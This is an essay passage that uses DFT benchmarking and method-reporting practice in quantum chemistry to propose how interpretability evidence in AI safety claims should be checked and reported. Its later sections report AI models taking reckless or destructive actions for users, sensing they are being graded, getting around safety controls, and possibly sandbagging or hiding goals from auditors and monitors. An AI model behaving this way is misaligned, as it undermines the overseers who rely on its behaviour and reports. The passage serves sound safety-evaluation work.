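Instead of correcting a fast calculation, chemists can train a neural network to replace all or part of a slow one. Microsoft's Skala, from 2025, replaces only the formula for the exchange-correlation energy. Its network takes ingredients from the third rung and learns how to combine them across different points in space. Luise and colleagues report errors of about 1 kcal/mol for the atomisation energies of small molecules. For chemistry in general, they report accuracy close to that of the best hybrids, without the computing time that exact exchange takes. Most of the training data came from composite calculations that approximate CCSD(T). More data of that kind would bring Skala's results closer to those of CCSD(T) but couldn't remove the errors in CCSD(T).

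Other models skip the density and predict energies directly from the positions of the atoms. Many recent ones use OMol25, Meta's 2025 dataset of 100 million calculations with the hybrid ωB97M-V. According to Chemistry World, these models are about as accurate as DFT with a fraction of the computation, and Markus Reiher, a critic of static benchmarks, announced the death of DFT at a conference that year.

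As Voss puts it, models trained on DFT to substitute for it can at best match the quality of their training data. A model that copied the ωB97M-V functional perfectly would still have that functional's average error of about 1.4 kcal/mol on barriers.

Models trained to reproduce quantum-chemistry calculations do so imperfectly, which adds errors of their own. Most of these models consider only atoms within a limited distance of each other, so they miss the attraction between charges further apart. In *MACE-POLAR-1*, Batatia, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) added long-range electrostatics to a model trained on OMol25. This improved accuracy fourfold over short-range models for the binding of small molecules to proteins. More training examples couldn't have supplied the long-range electrostatics that the short-range models lacked.

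Learned substitutes are also least reliable away from their training data. *Learning to Approximate Density Functionals* (Kalita, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a model of the kinetic energy of one particle in a box. With 80 training examples, it was accurate to within 1 kcal/mol on similar cases, where a conventional approximation was off by 160 kcal/mol. But finding a density requires calculating how the energy changes when the density changes in any direction, and the training examples covered only a few directions. The model's predicted changes oscillated wildly in the other directions. The team got usable densities by keeping the search close to the training examples.

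### Models that describe activations in words

Interpretability researchers have also begun to train substitutes. They train one language model to answer questions in words about another model's activations, such as whether that other model is about to refuse. To ask a question, a researcher inserts an activation into the trained model's input. Alexander Pan and colleagues trained such a model, LatentQA, in 2024, and Adam Karvonen and colleagues trained "activation oracles" on a wider mix of tasks in 2025. Each answer takes one short run, and the researcher doesn't need to train a new probe for every question.

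Like models trained on OMol25, these describers learn from labels that may be wrong. If the labels come from the text of a prompt, a describer learns to report what the text implies, which may differ from what the network computes. Interpretability also has no equivalent of ωB97M-V, whose errors chemists have measured on thousands of molecules.

One way to check a describer is to train a model not to reveal something, such as a word, and test whether the describer can identify it. The describer should do better with the activation than the same language model does without it. Millicent Li and colleagues found in 2025 that this comparison is essential, because describers succeeded on several existing benchmarks without access to the activations, and their descriptions often reflected the describing model's prior knowledge.

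A stricter check is to swap in an activation from a model with a different secret; the answer should change to match. Similarly, if the describer attributes a refusal to some feature of the prompt, patching that feature's representation should change the refusal. These interventions take more work, but testing a random sample is enough to estimate how often the descriptions are right. If 90 of 100 randomly chosen descriptions pass, the pass rate for all similar descriptions is probably between 84% and 96%.

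## Choosing a method and reporting a safety claim

A chemist who has read the benchmark tables still has to choose a method for a particular molecule and computer, and experienced chemists write guides to help with this. Interpretability researchers have much less guidance of this kind, although AI companies already cite interpretability results when assessing how dangerous a model is.

### From benchmarks to advice

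Bursch, Mewes and colleagues (2022), in *Best-Practice DFT Protocols for Basic Molecular Computational Chemistry*, take the decisions roughly in this order:

1. Check that one placement of the electrons describes the molecule well, because standard DFT is unreliable otherwise. A quick GGA calculation gives a first hint. If the energy gap between the highest filled orbital and the lowest empty one is below about 0.5 to 1 eV, the molecule may be a difficult case.
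2. Include the solvent, if the experiment uses one.
3. Search for the shapes a flexible molecule can take, because a measurement averages over all the shapes that are common at that temperature.
4. Choose a functional and a set of orbitals for the property in question.
5. Add the effects of vibration, heat and entropy before comparing the result with an experiment.

Choosing the functional is only the fourth step, and mistakes at the other steps can matter more. For example, entropy can change the result by tens of kcal/mol when two molecules join into one, while a good hybrid functional has an average error of 1 to 5 kcal/mol on most thermochemical sets in GSCDB137.

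The advice for the fourth step depends on the property, and the table lists some of the recommended methods. r2SCAN-3c combines the meta-GGA r2SCAN with a fairly small set of orbitals and corrections designed to go with it.

| Property | Faster choice | More accurate choice | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | r2SCAN-3c | PBE0-D4 | Very large sets of orbitals waste computing time |
| Energy differences between shapes | r2SCAN-3c | ωB97M-V | Aim for errors of 0.1 to 0.2 kcal/mol |
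| Reaction energy | r2SCAN-3c | ωB97M-V | Errors of 1 to 2 kcal/mol are often acceptable |
| Reaction barrier | – | ωB97M-V | Avoid GGAs and meta-GGAs, which often put barriers too low |
| Attraction between molecules | r2SCAN-3c | ωB97M-V | Check the error from a small set of orbitals |

The size of the molecule also limits the choice of method. For a small molecule, a chemist can use a double hybrid with many orbitals. Molecules of 50 to 100 atoms require compromises, and above 200 to 300 atoms, hybrids and double hybrids may take too long on ordinary hardware.

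One good compromise is to find the structure with a fast method, then run a slower one once to get the energy. This works because structures depend less on the functional than energies do. Chemists write the combination as ωB97M-V/QZ//r2SCAN-3c. The functional comes first, including any ending for its dispersion correction, followed by the set of orbitals (QZ is a large one). The method that gave the structure comes after the double slash. Another chemist can repeat most of the calculation from this line, though it leaves out the program and its numerical settings.

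Bursch and colleagues see no reason to omit the dispersion correction, except to study its effect. In one of their examples, a reaction joins two molecules into a pair of closely stacked rings. B3LYP gives a heat of reaction of −25.2 kcal/mol without the correction and −43.4 with it, compared with a reference value of −48.7. The experimental value, −41.9 ± 10.6, is too uncertain to show whether −43.4 or −48.7 is closer to the truth, so the comparison depends on a calculated reference.

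Bursch and colleagues prefer functionals that rarely give large errors to those with the best average accuracy, and they acknowledge that their recommendations rest partly on personal experience, not only on benchmark scores. They also recommend some of their own methods, so Loughborough University's *Best-Practice DFT Protocols* suggests treating their recommendation of r2SCAN-3c with some caution, although a group at Loughborough has begun to use it by default for structures. A chemist can test the advice by running two different classes of functional on a small version of the problem. Other guides, such as van de Streek and Johnson's *Best practices in ‘0 K’ DFT energy calculations on molecular crystal structures* (2026), cover more specialised work.

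### Why an outdated method survives

B3LYP/6-31G\* uses a small set of orbitals and no dispersion correction. These faults distort the calculated attraction between molecules in opposite directions, so a result may look right only because the errors partly cancel.

Liang and Head-Gordon write that chemists should phase out the combination of B3LYP and 6-31G\*. Even with a dispersion correction and a large set of orbitals, B3LYP's errors on barriers are about three times those of good hybrids. They still accept B3LYP for structures and for vibrations, where it does nearly as well as good hybrids, but their earlier tests showed that calculating vibrations reliably requires a larger set of orbitals than 6-31G\*.

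The combination remains in use partly because of software. Bursch and colleagues point out that some programs still have outdated methods as their defaults, which inexperienced users may accept. But manuals can also spread better advice. FACCTs' *General Recommendations*, in the manual for the program ORCA, refers users to the guide by Bursch and colleagues.

Another reason is comparability. *Current Trends in Computational Quantum Chemistry Studies on Antioxidant Radical Scavenging Activity* reports that chemists in that field chose B3LYP in about 47% of cases, and argues that using common functionals lets them compare their results with more earlier work. This is a real advantage, but results from the same functional share its errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

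Chemists can also arrive at the old choice by running a poor test. *Design and Optimization of Molecularly Imprinted Polymer Targeting Epinephrine Molecule* compared six functionals and three sets of orbitals by their energies and computing times, and recommended B3LYP with 6-31G, a set even smaller than 6-31G\*. It treated lower energies as better, but the functional that gives the lowest total energy for a molecule isn't necessarily the most accurate. Ranking the functionals by accuracy would have required comparing their results with reference values.

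Similar pressures exist in interpretability. Méloux and colleagues chose GPT-2 small because the original studies of several circuit-finding methods had used it, and they ran most of their analyses with the EAP-IG software's default settings. Both choices made their results easier to compare with earlier ones. But researchers may use the same defaults on newer models without testing them there.

### Checking the software separately from the theory

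Two chemists who use the same functional can get different answers because their programs solve the equations in different ways. *Reproducibility in density-functional theory calculations of solids* (Lejaeghere, Bihlmayer and colleagues, 2016) measured the size of these differences. A group of 69 developers and expert users ran 15 programs, with 40 ways of representing the electrons, on 71 single-element crystals. Every calculation used the PBE functional, so none of the differences came from the choice of functional.

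For each crystal they calculated the energy at volumes up to 6% above and below the natural volume $V_0$, and lined up the resulting curves at their lowest points. They then measured the typical gap between the curves from methods $a$ and $b$:

$$\Delta(a,b) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{0.12\,V_0}\int_{0.94V_0}^{1.06V_0}\big(E_b(V) - E_a(V)\big)^2\,dV}.$$

Programs that treat all the electrons explicitly agreed to within about 1 meV per atom, or 0.02 kcal/mol, averaged over the 71 crystals. High-quality experiments on copper, silver and gold differed by about the same amount. Most of the recent shortcuts for the inner electrons did nearly as well, while several older ones were much worse. Using a program's default settings instead of its most careful ones sometimes changed the result by a few meV per atom, more than switching between the best programs did.

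Lejaeghere and colleagues call this kind of agreement precision and distinguish it from accuracy, which is closeness to experiment. All the programs could agree and still be wrong, because PBE is approximate. But a developer can now check a new program against the others before considering whether the functional is accurate.

Interpretability researchers could check circuit-finding software in the same way. Two programs given the same network, prompts, replacement values and scoring rule should assign each connection the same score, apart from rounding. A larger difference would suggest a bug or a hidden setting. Researchers could then correct the problem before asking how much a circuit depends on the prompts or the method.

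### Interpretability in safety documents

AI developers publish system cards, which describe their tests of a new model, and risk reports, which assess how dangerous it is. Several of Anthropic's use interpretability as evidence. In a February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic stated that it did not believe the model had dangerous coherent goals, and rated the overall risk "very low but not negligible". According to a review by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, the evidence for this came from simulated scenarios, interpretability, monitoring of trial use and external testing. Readers therefore have to judge how much interpretability added to the rest.

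In April 2026, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on Claude Mythos Preview's activations about two thirds of the way through the network. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a set of notes on the system card, Anthropic used gradients to identify the features that mattered causally. Gradients only estimate a feature's effect, as in attribution patching, so the results need exact checks. *Section 4b*, from the same notes, describes an automated system that sampled transcripts from training and flagged some of them using features for concepts such as deception and awareness of being tested.

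According to Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*, Anthropic also suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested to see whether its behaviour changed. Intervening this way gives stronger evidence than only observing that a feature is active. The natural control is to suppress unrelated representations by the same amount, since any large disturbance might change behaviour.

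In its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Its interpretability analyses indicated that the model "is aware that these actions are transgressive" at the time. To test this, a researcher would check whether the features used in those analyses are also active during similar but harmless actions. The researcher would then change the features to see whether the model's choice depends on them.

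The same card contains a more numerical claim. Digital Applied (2026), a company that summarised it, reports that about 24% of training episodes in certain coding environments involved unspoken awareness of being graded. How many episodes really did depends on the detector's errors. If it catches a share $s$ of real cases and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, a measured rate $m$ corresponds to a true rate of

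$$p = \frac{m - f}{s - f}.$$

Suppose the detector catches 80% of real cases and the measured rate is 24%. The true rate is about 25% if the false alarm rate is 5%, and about 7% if it is 20%.

By September, Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had placed the analyses of the model's internals in a section on how reliable the other alignment tests were. Helping to judge those tests is a more modest role than proving a model safe, and it probably fits the evidence better.

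### Finding something and ruling it out

A few well-controlled interventions can show that a component affects a behaviour. But to claim that a model has no hidden goal, a developer also needs to know how often its detection method finds such goals in models that have them.

Let $p$ be the probability of a hidden goal before the audit and $d$ the detection rate. If the audit never gives false alarms and finds nothing, the probability falls to

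$$\frac{p(1-d)}{1-pd}.$$

In AuditBench, the auditing agent's average success rate was 51% on one group of models with planted behaviours and 22% on a harder group. If we initially thought a model had a 10% chance of having such a behaviour, an audit that found nothing would lower that chance to about 5% with a 51% success rate, but only to about 8% with a 22% success rate.

A developer can't apply these rates to its own model, because they come from one agent and versions of one model. It would have to plant goals in copies of its own model and count how many its auditors find. If they found 18 of 20, the detection rate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 68% to 99%. That rate could still overstate how often the auditors would find goals that arise during ordinary training.

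The summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September models includes both kinds of claim. Monitoring found Mythos 5.1 getting around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. It found no sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and no long-term strategic deception, but the summary gives no detection rate for either. Anthropic also says that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling its written reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks. A detection rate measured on an earlier model might therefore be too high for this one.

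Despite the lack of findings, Anthropic in the same card raised its assessment of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low", because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

Outside reviewers can catch some gaps in safety arguments. In its pilot sabotage report of October 2025, Anthropic wrote that METR and an internal review team had endorsed its estimate of the risk but doubted some of the evidence and reasoning. Readers also need to know exactly what a test covered. Three days after publishing a risk update in April 2026, Anthropic clarified that attempts to defeat its monitoring system had targeted only one key component.

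### A reporting standard, with an example

A fixed list would make such gaps easier to notice. The list in the table is an inference from the evidence in both fields, and no group of researchers has adopted it. The example is an invented claim that 40 attention heads make a coding model choose an unsafe function over a safe one when nobody will review its code.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Estimand | Average fall in the logit difference (unsafe function minus safe one) when all 40 heads take their activations from the corrupted prompt |
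| Model version | Release of 3 March, with 5,120 attention heads |
| Inputs | Clean prompts state that nobody will review the code; corrupted prompts state that a colleague will |
| Method and computing cost | Attribution patching on 400 pairs to rank all heads, then exact patching of the top 200 on 100 pairs to choose 40; with all checks, about 92,000 forward and 400 backward passes |
| Error on similar cases | For 300 random heads outside the top 200, attribution patching has a mean absolute error of 0.01 and a $Q_{95}$ of 0.04 |
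| Stability | 31 of the 40 heads appear in at least 90 of 100 bootstrap circuits |
| Exact checks | On 400 new pairs, patching the 40 heads removes 2.4 ± 0.2 of a difference of 3.0; 100 random sets of 40 heads remove 0.1 on average and 0.5 at most |
| What would overturn the claim | Patching removes less than half the difference with new wordings, or doesn't reduce unsafe functions in complete programs |

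A short label in the chemists' style could go with the claim: activation patching/reviewed prompt/logit difference//attribution patching. The method after the double slash is the one used to rank the heads.

The heads account for 80% of the difference and random sets for almost none, which supports the claim so far. The researcher then tries prompts that only hint that nobody will look at the code. On these prompts, patching the same heads removes 0.9 of a difference of 2.8, or 32%. That is less than half, so the general claim fails the researcher's criterion. The results still support a narrower claim about prompts that state outright that there will be no review. Without a criterion set in advance, the researcher might have reported the 80% and mentioned the hinting prompts as a topic for future work.

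The entries also don't show that these are the only heads involved. Even if none of the 300 random heads has an effect above 0.1, a spot check of that size can't rule out that up to about 1% of the other 4,920 heads, or about 49, exceed it.

The developer also could not conclude that disabling the 40 heads makes the model safe. That would be a claim of absence, which would need tests known to detect unsafe code produced in other ways.

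### Objections to a standard

The example needs 92,000 forward passes, including 40,000 for the random sets of heads. That is fewer than the 512,000 needed for exact patching of every head on 100 pairs, but still too many for every exploratory idea. Chemists match the method to the task, and interpretability researchers could keep the full list of checks for claims that a safety decision depends on. Checking stability takes almost no extra compute if they store the scores for each prompt. Measuring detection rates takes the most work because someone has to train the test models. A developer without the resources to do that can still report that it found nothing and that the detection rate is unknown.

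A full table could also make a claim look more certain than it is. The ± 0.2 in the example covers only the choice of prompts, while changing the wording cut the share of the difference from 80% to 32%. Chemists had the same problem with the buckyball complex, where CCSD(T) and DMC differed by far more than their error bars. Each interval therefore needs a note on what it covers. If nobody has measured an error, it is more honest to use a phrase like Anthropic's "very low but not negligible" than to invent a percentage, though the phrase is harder to check.

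The most serious objection is that interpretability is too young for a standard. The list works for claims about components, but less well for models that describe activations in words. A convention can also persist long after it stops being useful, as B3LYP/6-31G\* did in quantum chemistry.

But in chemistry, Pople's rule of fixing a method in advance helped persuade DFT's sceptics, and it didn't specify which method to use. The list above doesn't specify a method either, and it sets no pass mark such as the proposed minimum overlap of 0.8 between circuits. Researchers could revise the list as they learn which items predict failures, and drop those that don't.
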